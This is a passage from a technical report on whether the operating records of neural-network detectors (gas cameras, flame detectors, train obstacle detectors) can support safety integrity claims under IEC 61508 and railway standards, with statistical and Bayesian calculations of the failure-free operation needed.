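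The features the maker includes also affect how the camera is classified. If users could write rules that combine several detection zones with a wind sensor, the camera would start to look like a programmable controller, with a ceiling of SIL 2. If site engineers could retrain the network on local footage, that would go far beyond adjusting a few parameters, and the camera would no longer count as a fixed-program device.

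On balance, the sealed camera belongs in the fixed-program category, because IEC sorts devices by what the user can program. The objection works better as a reason to demand more evidence. A note to IEC clause 11.5.3 allows the level of detail in the evidence to depend on the complexity of the device.

### What an owner could document

The Observer-i, a gas leak detector, gives some idea of how far an owner would get with a prior-use argument. MSA's *GASSONIC OBSERVER-i Ultrasonic Gas Leak Detector* (2014) introduced the device, which detects the ultrasound of escaping gas, in April 2014. General Monitors' *Observer i Data Sheet* (2024) reports that its makers trained a neural network on recordings of gas leaks and industrial background noise. According to Gassonic's instruction manual (2014), the network leaves the factory already trained and needs no training on site, which the fixed-program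 reading requires.

Most of the paperwork would be easy. The user can choose the detection mode, the network's sensitivity level, a cut-off frequency and an alarm delay. The detector displays its software revision at start-up, and the plant's control system can read the revision, serial number and main settings over a data link. The detector also logs faults, alarms, calibrations and maintenance.

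Some of the settings show why clause 11.5.4 requires these details. In "Enhanced Mode", the network classifies whether a sound comes from a leak. In "Classic Mode", the detector does not use the network's output and raises the alarm when the sound exceeds a set level, as an older model did. Ten years of use in Classic Mode would therefore provide no evidence about the network.

The defaults need checking as well. Gassonic gives a factory sensitivity level of 54 decibels, while the later General Monitors data sheet lists 59 decibels as the default. According to that data sheet, the detector covers 28 metres at 54 decibels and 17 metres at 59 decibels for a methane leak of 0.1 kilograms a second. An owner who relied on experience with old units and left new ones at their defaults could have gaps in coverage.

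The Observer-i also tests itself every 15 minutes by playing a sound to its microphone and comparing the level with a reference. This catches a blocked or broken microphone, but it doesn't test whether the network would recognise a leak.

For the invented gas camera, the position would be roughly this:

| Requirement | Could the owner document it? |
|---|---|
| Revision number | Yes, ideally with a checksum of the weights |
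| Settings, defaults and modes of use | Yes |
| Unused features | Yes, by disabling them or testing for interference |
| Output signals | Yes |
| Input signals | Only loosely, because the input is a picture |
| Manufacturer's configuration management | Only if the maker opens its training records |
| Similar operating environments | Partly, if the owner records visual conditions |
| SIL 3: representative use or testing | Probably, with controlled gas releases |
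| SIL 3: appropriate software standards | For the ordinary code, but hardly for the network |
| SIL 3: low enough probability of dangerous failure | No |

The last two rows rule out SIL 3 for now. Assessors have no settled standard to check trained networks against. The failure probability is the harder obstacle, because ten leaks can't support a claim anywhere near the SIL 3 limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. Adding a second camera with the same weights to the same pipework would not solve this, because both could miss the same leak. The IEC warns that identical failures reduce the benefit of redundancy.

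SIL 1 and SIL 2 are more troubling because their requirements are much easier to meet. At these levels, the clause for fixed-program devices does not require the owner to show a failure probability for the software. Clause 11.9 requires a calculated failure figure for each safety function, but the calculation covers only random failures. An owner could therefore admit the camera to a SIL 2 function with every document in order while its network missed five leaks in 100, and no figure in the file would show the missed leaks. A careful assessor would demand controlled releases and a count of missed leaks before accepting the camera. The note on complexity gives the assessor grounds to ask for this, but the clause does not specify how many releases would be enough.

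### Neural networks already in use as detectors

Learned detectors have been on the market for about 20 years. General Monitors (2006) announced that its FL4000 flame detector, which uses a neural network, had received approval for hazardous areas, and named refineries and chemical plants among the places to use it. A diagram in MSA's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024) shows four infrared channels feeding the neural network, which classifies the signals before they reach the alarm outputs, so the network is part of the safety function.

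The detector qualified through certification rather than prior use. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024), first issued in 2009, declares the FL4000H version fit for low-demand functions up to SIL 3 after an assessment against Parts 1, 2 and 3. The Observer-i's data sheet also lists an FM certificate for SIL 3. Under clause 11.5.2, an owner who buys a certified detector can rely on the certificate instead of a record of prior use.

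The certificate gives the FL4000H an average probability of failure on demand of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, assuming a proof test every 90 days and repairs that take four hours. A standard approximation reproduces that figure from the hardware failure rates alone:

PFD ≈ λDU × (T/2 + R) + λDD × R

Here λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that the detector's self-checks don't find (1.28 × 10⁻⁸ per hour), λDD is the rate of those they do find (2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour), T is the 2,160 hours between proof tests, and R is the repair time. The first term comes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the second to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The sum doesn't include the probability that the network fails to recognise a fire that reaches four healthy sensors. If the network missed one fire in 100, the true probability of failure would be about 400 times the certified one.

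FM Approvals also considered the software. Its certificate covers systematic faults by declaring compliance with Part 3 rather than by giving a number. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) describes the reliability figures as a prediction, so they don't come from a service record. It also tells users to confirm after any loss of power that the sensitivity setting has not changed. An owner relying on prior use would have to think of this check on their own.

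General Monitors assumes in the manual that buyers will install the detector in a safety instrumented system, but does not name any plant that has done so. There appears to be no published case of an owner accepting a learned detector on prior use, though private examples may exist because such assessments usually stay in company files. The flame detector would be a better candidate than the gas camera, because it interprets four signals instead of a whole picture and some owners may have run it for many years on the same software. However, owners have little reason to attempt a prior-use argument for the flame detector because it already has a certificate.

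## What credit does rail give to operating history?

Developers can't use the prior-use clause for the train's obstacle detector, because European railways have their own standards. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026) describes the signalling standards as the rail sector's equivalent of IEC 61508, and a product that complies with them needs no further check against IEC 61508 itself. Developers can use operating history in a railway's safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) in several ways. They can offer field experience with a product as evidence under EN 50129, the standard for signalling electronics. They can include existing equipment and software under special rules. They can also use an older system's record to set the safety target for a new one.

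### Field experience under EN 50129

EN 50129 gives a figure for how much service counts as evidence, although it is a signalling standard and an obstacle detector on a train is not signalling equipment in the narrow sense. For SIL 3 and 4, its 2003 edition recommended one million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment. It also recommended a safety analysis and detailed records of changes, even minor ones. Schäbe and Braband point out that the standard gave no explanation for these recommendations.

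The 2018 edition dropped the million hours. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch publication of that edition, sets these conditions for field experience:

- the specification has not changed;
- at least ten systems have run in different applications;
- the record covers at least 100,000 operating hours and at least one year.

The product must also have shown no hazardous faults in operation. The conditions are the same for every SIL, so a SIL 4 product needs no more experience than a SIL 1 product.

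The credit is small, though. Functional testing and design reviews are "highly recommended" at every SIL, and developers normally have to explain why they left out a technique with that grade. Field experience is only "recommended", and a footnote makes it optional. The same annex treats it as impossible to quantify how well developers have avoided systematic faults, which may be why the required hours don't rise with the SIL.

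The vendor or operator has to document the product's version, its users, its operating hours, and the procedures for finding, recording and removing faults. They must also explain how they chose the systems in the record, which makes it harder for the obstacle detector's maker to count only trains on quiet, well-fenced lines. The maker would probably struggle most to show "different applications". If all 500 trains work the same line, an assessor could reasonably treat them as one application, however many hours they run.

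A new edition came out in May 2026, and BSI will withdraw the 2018 edition on 31 May 2029. The foreword lists only one significant change to this annex, a new column for functions below SIL 1, so the provision on field experience probably remains.

EN 50129 applies the term "proven in use" to engineering tools, such as a program that generates signalling control tables. For a tool, NEN accepts qualitative evidence: a list of projects, known anomalies and successive versions, and periodic checks that the tool still suits its purpose. The maker of the detector can't use this provision, because the detector is part of the product.

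### How far a million hours goes

Neither the old figure nor the new one is nearly enough to demonstrate SIL 3 or 4 statistically. The SIL 3 band allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. A detector with ten times that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of running for a million hours without a dangerous failure, and its rate would be 100 times the SIL 4 limit.

Schäbe and Braband quote 300,000 failure-free hours for a SIL 1 claim. Each higher level allows a tenth of the failure rate of the level below, so it needs ten times as many hours.

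| Basis | Operating hours | Time for 500 trains to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50129 (2018), any SIL | 100,000 | 12 days, but the record must cover a year |
| Statistical claim, SIL 1 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| EN 50129 (2003), SIL 3 and 4 | 1 million | 4 months, but the record must cover two years |
| Statistical claim, SIL 2 | 3 million | 1 year |
| Statistical claim, SIL 3 | 30 million | 10 years |
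| Statistical claim, SIL 4 | 300 million | 100 years |

So a million hours supports a SIL 1 claim, but 100,000 hours is too few even for that. A mass-produced signalling device might reach 300 million hours in about a year, with 34,000 units running day and night. The trains would need a century to reach that total, and the model's weights would have to stay the same throughout.

The figures in EN 50129 make more sense as a minimum for considering field experience alongside tests, analyses and reviews. A year of operation on ten different railways should expose a detector that fails in tunnels or mistakes signal posts for people, but it can't show whether a product is SIL 2 or SIL 4.

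Operating hours also overstate the evidence here, as they do for the gas camera. NEN warns that if no hardware fails during the operating period, nobody can claim that service has tested the self-test routines, because there were no faults for them to find. Similarly, 100,000 hours of clear track show only that a detector rarely triggers braking when there is no obstacle. Suppose that each train has to brake for an obstacle ten times a year, or once in 600 hours. Then 100,000 hours of operation would include about 170 obstacles, perhaps only a handful of them people.

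### Equipment and software that already exist

A railway could also buy a detector that another railway already uses. The draft of the new EN 50129 in CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) defines a pre-existing item as one that already exists and was not developed specifically for the current project. A finished detector from a freight operator's supplier would meet this definition, but a network that the supplier trains for this project would not. An existing network retrained on pictures of the new route probably would not either.

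The rules in the 2018 edition cover complex items for which engineers have no complete functional model, which reasonably describes a neural network. NEN warns that using such items for safety work is normally inefficient because demonstrating their safety can be so demanding, but it allows for two situations in which reuse may still be worthwhile.

One route is for a complete system that already complies with another safety standard. The developers trace the existing evidence and close any gaps, and an independent assessor confirms that they have done enough. A detector designed for cars might be accepted this way, though the gaps in its evidence would be large.

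In the other, the equipment performs only part of a safety function. The detector fits this description, since the brakes do the rest. The developers need to know its functions, interfaces, constraints, failure rate and conditions of use, and they need a strategy for product changes, such as switching off automatic updates. Then they have to deal with each hazardous way in which it can fail. For the detector, the most serious is failing to report a person on the track. The developers have three options:

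- show that the failure can't credibly occur, because of the equipment's internal architecture, data structure or physical properties;
- provide a complete safety demonstration at the required SIL;
- add something outside the equipment that catches the failure and brings the train to a safe state in time.

The first option is unworkable for an image recogniser. The third needs a second, independent way of detecting the person, like the two-channel design that Gleirscher and colleagues proposed for freight trains. Our hypothetical trains have a single channel, so the maker would have to provide the complete demonstration. An operating record could help establish the detector's failure rate, but the options don't include using it in place of the demonstration.

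In the 2011 edition of EN 50128, a railway software standard, the clause on pre-existing software set no number of operating hours that would excuse developers from its requirements. They had to document what the software was meant to do, its interfaces and its assumptions about its environment, and include it in the validation of the whole program. At SIL 3 and 4 they also had to analyse its possible failures and have a strategy for detecting them and protecting the system. According to NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023), EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in November 2023. The scope given by SIST (2024), the Slovenian standards body, allows pre-existing software if it meets specific requirements.

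A detector bought as a finished product can count as pre-existing software, but that status earns it very little credit. It also doesn't settle how EN 50716 treats machine learning itself. *AI in Railway Software*, a white paper from the supplier Critical Software, argues that the standard prohibits AI and machine learning as an element of the software architecture at any SIL. "Prohibits" may be too strong. The harshest grade in EN 50129 is "not recommended", and a developer may still use a technique graded that way after explaining why. If EN 50716 works in the same way, a good service record might form part of the explanation, but an assessor would want much more.

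A draft amendment is unlikely to change this. CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026) argues that standards for verifying machine learning are too immature to justify less restrictive provisions. DIN's *Railway Applications*, a project page, describes the amendment as informative guidance on AI tools for software development, with no new technical requirements. The amendment should help programmers who want to use a language model to draft requirements or review code, but not the makers of learned detectors.

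### Another system's record as the benchmark

European law gives operating history a different role. Under the common safety method for risk assessment, set out in a 2013 EU regulation, a railway can judge whether a risk is acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the new system with a similar one that has already proved safe enough in use. Thomas and Conrad (2025) work through these options for learned detectors in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* and find no accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning in rail or any other industry.

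The comparison method uses the old system's operating record to justify the target, and the developers of the new system still have to show that it meets that target. The obstacle detector's own service record would therefore not help its developers here, although after some years it might make the detector a reference for its successors.

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades, but Thomas and Conrad don't consider them similar enough for comparison because they run in a protected environment. A railway could adopt some of the metros' safety objectives, but it can't use their record to determine how often a machine may miss a person on an open line, because fences, tunnels and platform doors prevent many of the collisions that the train's detector would have to prevent there.

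The other candidate is the human driver. Industry is discussing this option, but nobody has good figures for how well drivers detect obstacles. Thomas and Conrad think the simple assumption of one driver error in 1,000 hours would lead to comparatively demanding targets for a detector. The figure doesn't translate directly into a target, since a driver's lapse is dangerous only when something is on the line. According to recent studies of railway accidents that Thomas and Conrad cite, drivers could have avoided only 30% of collisions, even in good visibility.

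If that second figure is right, a detector could match a human driver while failing to prevent most collisions. But I would be wary of turning that figure into a permitted miss rate of 70%.

Some of those collisions happen because a train can't stop within the distance at which anyone could have seen the obstacle, and a detector wouldn't shorten the braking distance. A fair comparison would count only obstacles that a driver could have seen in time. A German working group is drafting a specification of human driving performance, DIN SPEC 91516, which might supply better figures.

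France has a related principle, "globally at least equivalent" (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The word "globally" allows trade-offs between hazards. A driverless train might miss more fallen branches than a driver does, but it would remove the risk of a tired driver passing a stop signal. To use the principle, the railway would need sound accident figures for the existing service and a credible prediction for the new one, so the uncertainty about the detector's miss rate remains.

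Explicit risk estimation doesn't need a reference system. Thomas and Conrad report that one such analysis produced targets for selected automated driving functions that started at SIL 1 and reached SIL 3 in exceptional cases. Building on that work, safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate.

What a service record can prove depends heavily on the target. With ten obstacles per train a year, the 500 trains meet 5,000 obstacles annually. Detecting about 300 in a row without a miss would support a 1% target at 95% confidence, and the fleet would meet that many in three weeks, whereas a SIL 3 claim would take ten years. The 1% target is less strict, because a detector that misses 1% of obstacles on these trains fails dangerously about once in 60,000 hours, which is too often even for SIL 1. Three weeks is also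 enough only if someone notices every miss and the 300 obstacles are a fair sample of what trains meet in all seasons.

### What safe.trAIn relied on

The safe.trAIn project built an example safety case for an obstacle detector much like the invented one and had it assessed, although the case covered only certain functions and AI-specific questions. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the argument, which rests on 22 "AI safety concerns". These are known weaknesses of AI that could make a system less safe, such as inaccurate data labels or a lack of robustness. The developers must show that they have sufficiently dealt with each one.

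Developers first break a concern into smaller goals that suit the particular train. Robustness, for example, has to include fog and heavy rain for a train on a regional line, but not for a vehicle that stays inside a factory. They then write checkable requirements, with numerical thresholds where possible, and choose methods for producing the evidence. Setting the thresholds takes expert judgement, because the effect of a given weakness on the safety of the whole train may be unknown. The list of concerns may also be incomplete, and Zeller and Schnitzer advise developers to extend it.

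Most of the evidence comes from development. The developers check the training data, measure the model's performance, test its robustness, review design decisions and run the software on its target hardware. They use field evidence to address a concern about operational data. They collect it by running the detector on a test track, or in "shadow mode" during normal service, when it processes real scenes but doesn't control the train. Zeller and Schnitzer give no minimum number of hours or obstacles for either method, and make no proven-in-use claim.

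Shadow mode still looks like the most promising source of operating history for a learned detector. A railway could collect thousands of hours on its own lines while a driver remained responsible for braking. This arrangement would resemble the gas cameras that only alert operators, with the advantage that engineers could compare the detector's output with what the driver did.

The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the concerns:

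- the gap between synthetic and real training data;
- unreliable behaviour in rare or extreme situations ("corner cases");
- uncertainty in the model and its surroundings;
- data drift, meaning a change in the inputs after the train enters service.

Methods for detecting drift exist, but the project had not applied them to its train, and it did not address uncertainty. These gaps matter for any later claim based on operating history, because a short record will contain few corner cases, and without a reliable drift monitor the operator may not notice that an old record no longer describes current conditions.

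The project also set aside concept drift because it assumed that obstacles would not change much over the life of a train. Its example is that people won't evolve in that time. The assumption is convincing for people, but less so for vehicles and other objects on the line.

The project designed what it calls a safe MLOps process for operation and updates. MLOps (machine-learning operations) is the practice of developing, releasing and monitoring models in a continuous cycle. The project's process combines the ordinary railway engineering life cycle with separate life cycles for data and models and for safety assurance. An independent assessor has to accept the safety case before the train enters service, and the operator then monitors safety-relevant parameters.

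When developers change the model, an automated pipeline can repeat many of the tests and produce new evidence for the safety case. Experts still have to judge some results, and reviews remain manual. This process suits a detector that developers expect to improve, whereas the field-experience provision in EN 50129 suits a product that stays essentially unchanged. The process doesn't establish how much of the old version's service record still counts after an update.

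Thomas and Conrad expect measures applied to a learned component alone to bring it only to "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, or perhaps to an initial level of safety integrity. One measure they suggest is to divide the detector's operating conditions into many small, precisely described sets, and check that the training data represent each set and that the model performs well in it. The same division would improve a service record, because an assessor could see how many obstacles the trains had met at night in rain instead of a single total of hours. For higher levels, Thomas and Conrad would rely on the design of the whole system, including conventional monitors, diverse networks like those that Morikawa and Matsubara compared, and checks of the detector's output against maps and satellite positions.

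## How much failure-free operation does a safety claim need?

The railway figures of 300,000 hours for SIL 1 and 300 million hours for SIL 4 come from a calculation that applies to any component that fails dangerously at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ failures per hour, the probability that the component runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT), which falls as λ or T increases.

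To show that the rate is below some limit, an assessor asks how likely a clean record would be if the rate were exactly at the limit. Suppose the chance is 5%. A component that bad, or worse, would produce a clean record at most one time in 20, and statisticians say that the record supports the limit with 95% confidence. If C is the confidence and λ is now the limit, the hours needed are

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

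At 95% confidence, the required number of failure-free hours is about 3 divided by the failure-rate limit, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. The SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour therefore requires about 3 million hours. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 70%, it becomes 1.2, which gives the ISO 26262 figure of 12 million hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The same reasoning applies to functions that act on demand. If each demand has a probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the number of failure-free demands needed for confidence C is ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). At 95% confidence and small p, this is very close to 3/p. A SIL 2 claim, with p at 1%, needs 299 failure-free demands.

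The table gives rounded figures at 95% confidence. The zero-failure columns agree with the figures in Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) for the upper limit of each band.

| SIL | Hours, no dangerous failure | Hours, one dangerous failure | Demands, no failure | Demands, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 30 | 47 |
| 2 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 300 | 470 |
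| 3 | 30 million | 47 million | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 4 | 300 million | 470 million | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The columns for one failure use a more general formula from ISO 26262, which Analog Devices explains. The formula replaces the logarithm with a value from the chi-squared distribution. The multiplier rises from 3.0 with no failures to 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

So a single failure raises the required exposure by about 58%, provided that nobody changes the component. Some engineers reject this allowance. Analog Devices reports their view that a supplier should fix the cause of any systematic failure and restart the count from zero. Whether any of the old record still counts after such a fix is a separate problem. The allowance also assumes that the assessor chose the rule in advance. If a supplier stops at 3 million hours when the record is clean and otherwise carries on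 to 4.7 million, a bad component has two chances to pass, and the probability of accepting one whose failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Passing the test is harder than meeting the limit

A 95% confidence level means that a component slightly worse than the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the test. If a maker submitted 100 such networks, about five would pass by luck, and all five would be bad. The confidence level is therefore not the probability that a particular component is good enough. To calculate that probability, the assessor also needs some belief about the component from before the test.

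The test can also reject components that meet the limit. A detector whose true rate is exactly at the SIL 3 limit would average three dangerous failures in 30 million hours, and has only a 5% chance of having none. To have an even chance of no failures, it must be about four times better than the limit. To have a 90% chance, it must be 28 times better, which is well inside the SIL 4 band. A maker whose network only just meets SIL 3 will therefore probably never demonstrate it this way.

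### The trains and the cameras

The 500 trains build up 3 million hours a year, and the 2,000 gas cameras meet about 200 leaks a year.

| SIL | Trains, no dangerous failure | Trains, one | Cameras, no missed leak | Cameras, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 10 years | 16 years | 15 years | 24 years |
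| 4 | 100 years | 160 years | 150 years | 240 years |

SIL 2 looks achievable for both fleets. SIL 3 would take most of the equipment's working life, with no change to the weights during that time, and SIL 4 is not achievable.

The camera figures depend on the maker having records from the whole fleet. A plant owner with 20 cameras encounters two leaks a year and would need 150 years to reach the SIL 2 figure. The figures also depend on counting leaks rather than operating hours. The fleet runs for about 17.5 million hours a year, so a maker who wrongly used the hourly column would reach the SIL 3 figure in 20 months, after only about 340 leaks.

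### Why anyone expects a constant rate

All of this assumes a constant failure rate, which is an odd assumption for software. Schäbe and Braband justify it by treating each fault separately. Each fault produces its own series of failures, and the times between them can follow almost any pattern. They then combine the series and apply a theorem that Bronius Grigelionis published in 1963, which shows that the total of many independent series approaches a Poisson process if each series contributes only rarely. They compare this with the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small independent effects tends towards a bell curve.

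Schäbe and Braband think it is enough if the conditions for their model hold approximately and are plausible.

Rarity and independence deserve the most attention with a neural network. If the gas camera has hundreds of small weaknesses, each triggered by some unusual scene, the theorem fits it rather well. If nine missed leaks in ten happen in fog, one series dominates the total and the misses arrive when the fog does. The average over several years might still be steady, but a clean dry summer would say very little. (Correlated failures like these, and failures that nobody records, are a problem for the data as well as for the theorem.)

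Schäbe and Braband's figure of 50,000 flawless hours for the Therac-25 is a rough estimate. They assume that the eleven machines in use gave 20 machine-years of service between 1983 and 1987, each treating 20 patients a day on 250 working days a year. That makes 100,000 treatments, and they place half of them before the first overdose, on 3 June 1985.

The formula can also be used to find an upper limit on the failure rate from a clean record. With 95% confidence, 50,000 treatments without an overdose support a rate below 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. By January 1987 the machines had given about 100,000 treatments with six overdoses, which matches that limit, so the earlier clean record was compatible with a machine this dangerous.

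The timing fits a constant rate less well. All six overdoses fell in the second half of the assumed experience, which would have a one in 64 chance of happening if the rate were constant. One likely reason is that the operators got faster at typing. A second fault, unrelated to typing, occurred when a variable that the program kept adding to overflowed to zero, which made the program skip its safety checks. Schäbe and Braband also suspect that the manufacturer modified the software during the period.

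The demand column applies only to low-demand functions, so it can't be used for the Therac-25, which treated 20 patients a day. Someone who counted each session as a demand and looked up 50,000 in that column would have wrongly concluded that the machine qualified for SIL 4.

### What testing alone can't show

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a clean run if the observer knew nothing about the program beforehand. With one standard way of representing such ignorance, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ clean ones is

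t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after any clean period there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be clean. For the trains, a clean first year is enough for a SIL 2 claim at 95% confidence, but an observer with no other knowledge should give only even odds on a clean second year.

Their main concern was civil aircraft, where the usual requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. To reach a median of 10⁹ hours before the first failure, the ignorant observer would need to see 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. They thought the requirement wasn't unreasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

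Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem. In their data from a command and control system, where each fault was repaired as it was found, nearly 12 times as much running increased the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed first, so each later repair removes less risk. They also cite data on other large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

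An observer can start with a stronger belief in the system's reliability, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one example, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand hours. To reach the target, the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

Other writers have often said that the paper sets a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they set no such number, because the limit varies with the product and the available evidence. They add that faster computers make much longer simulated tests practical, so the doubt shifts to the simulator and to whatever judges the outputs. This applies strongly to image recognisers. A developer could show the gas camera a million artificial leaks in a short time,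 but an assessor would then want to know how closely the artificial gas resembles real gas.

### The dispute over Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7, which is guidance and not a requirement, lists ten times as much failure-free operation as Schäbe and Braband or Ladkin and Littlewood do, because IEC used the strict end of each SIL band and they used the lenient end. A SIL 2 claim therefore needs evidence for 10⁻⁷ failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁶. At 95% confidence, the annex gives 3 million hours for SIL 1, rising to 3 billion for SIL 4, or 300 demands rising to 300,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table.

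The strict end of the range makes sense if the component may account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function, as Analog Devices suggests. The trains would then need 10 years of failure-free operation for SIL 2 and 100 for SIL 3, and the cameras would need 15 and 150. The assessor and supplier should first agree on which end to use.

In June 2013 Ladkin wrote to a mailing list for safety engineers that people generally found the data requirements for proven-in-use claims "overwhelming", and that most thought it implausible that companies would have enough data of the right quality even for SIL 2. Jones (2013) defended the requirement in his reply, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, writing "No data no SIL 2 qualification." He blamed a culture in software engineering of not measuring things and not keeping the results.

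In a message with the same title, Thomas (2013) called for safeguards in addition to numerical evidence. Independent auditors would certify the company's process for recording failures and software changes, and re-audit it every year. The company would report every failure and change to an independent assessor. If the safety case no longer held, the owner would have to make the system safe by other means or take it out of service.

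Jones's answer seems right in principle, since a shortage of evidence is no reason to lower the standard of proof. The requirement for operating hours is also easier to meet now than in 2013, because connected cameras and trains can log their own running time. However, those logs don't show how many leaks a camera missed.

A deeper disagreement is whether the statistics apply to software at all. The demand figures are based on modelling a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor call this fundamentally flawed for most software. They imagine a program whose 16-bit counter makes it fail after 65,535 successful runs. Another mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. They also doubt that running a million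 copies for an hour each shows what one copy will do over a million hours.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, correctly replies that their examples break the model's conditions, which he and Littlewood had set out strictly. The program must behave as though it keeps no memory from one run to the next, someone must detect every failure, and the future mix of inputs must be identical to the past one, not just similar. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode that stops its normal function. If the new application occasionally sends the input that switches this mode on, and the old one never did, the program will keep failing even though the mix of inputs is almost identical.

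They apply the same conditions to a supplier whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without failure, more than three times the SIL 3 figure. One run lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its exact sequence of inputs will almost certainly never recur. They can't see how the supplier could show that future inputs will match past ones.

But Daniels and Tudor have a good case on practical grounds, because a model is of limited use to suppliers who can hardly ever verify its conditions. The statistical approach works best on simple protection software that returns to the same starting state after each demand. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* cites the approach's success with protection systems in British nuclear power stations.

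A frozen image network comes closer to this than an operating system does. If it processes each picture separately, it has no counter to overflow and no memory of the previous picture, although the code around it may have both. The difficulty is its inputs, because no two pictures of a refinery or a railway line are identical. The objection about a million copies also matters, since 500 trains can accumulate the operating record needed for SIL 2 in one year, which includes only one winter.

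The argument was still going in August 2024. In another exchange on the mailing list, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, an Australian assessor objected to the new draft of the annex on the familiar ground that software execution is deterministic.

### Starting from a partial belief

The zero-failure formula uses only the operating record. The maker usually knows more, for example from tests before release, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor states a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates those probabilities using the record. But nobody can honestly supply a probability for every possible rate, so the assessor has to make up some of the details. When the record contains few failures or none, the result depends heavily on those details.

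Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only one limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that this network misses no more than one leak in 1,000". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and CBI reports the lowest final confidence that any of them gives.

For a clean record, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the worst prior has only two possible failure rates. If the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit p, the final confidence after n clean demands is at least

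θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the 90% statement above applies to the gas camera, and the claim is SIL 2, with a limit of one miss in 100 leaks. Imagine 1,000 candidate networks. In the worst case, 900 are good and miss exactly one leak in 1,000, and the other 100 are bad and miss very slightly more than one in 100. After 83 leaks, about 828 of the good networks and about 43 of the bad ones will have missed none. A network with no misses therefore has a 95% chance of being good (828 out of 871).

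The bad networks are only slightly bad because slightly bad networks are the hardest to catch. Nearly all networks that missed half of all leaks would have been caught within the first few leaks.

So 83 leaks are enough, instead of the 299 that the zero-failure formula requires, and the cameras reach SIL 2 in five months instead of 18. The saving depends entirely on the prior confidence. In the next table, the goal is always ten times stricter than the claimed limit.

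| Confidence beforehand that the component meets the goal | Cameras, SIL 2 | Trains, SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 569 leaks (2.8 years) | 57 million hours (19 years) |
| 50% | 326 leaks (1.6 years) | 33 million hours (11 years) |
| 90% | 83 leaks (5 months) | 8.3 million hours (2.8 years) |
| Zero-failure formula, no prior | 299 leaks (1.5 years) | 30 million hours (10 years) |

An assessor who starts with low confidence in the safety claim needs more evidence than the ordinary formula requires. For the cameras, this applies when initial confidence is below about 56%. If the assessor starts at 90%, the operating record only has to raise confidence by five percentage points to reach 95%.

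The argument works only if the goal is stricter than the claim. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the network meets the SIL 2 limit itself, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, no number of leaks handled without failure will raise that figure, because the good networks might all be exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it, and the two would produce failure-free records almost equally often. Failure-free operation also cannot support a limit stricter than the goal, however long it continues.

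The worst case also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. For cameras that have caught 83 leaks without a miss, their result gives at least a 78% chance of catching all 200 leaks in the following year. In the worst case for this question, the bad networks miss about 0.7% of leaks instead of slightly more than 1%. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another will give an overly optimistic result.

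The method also assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad point out that small departures from this assumption can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that an assessor who has weak evidence and doubts about independence can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate.

### What prior confidence is worth in miles

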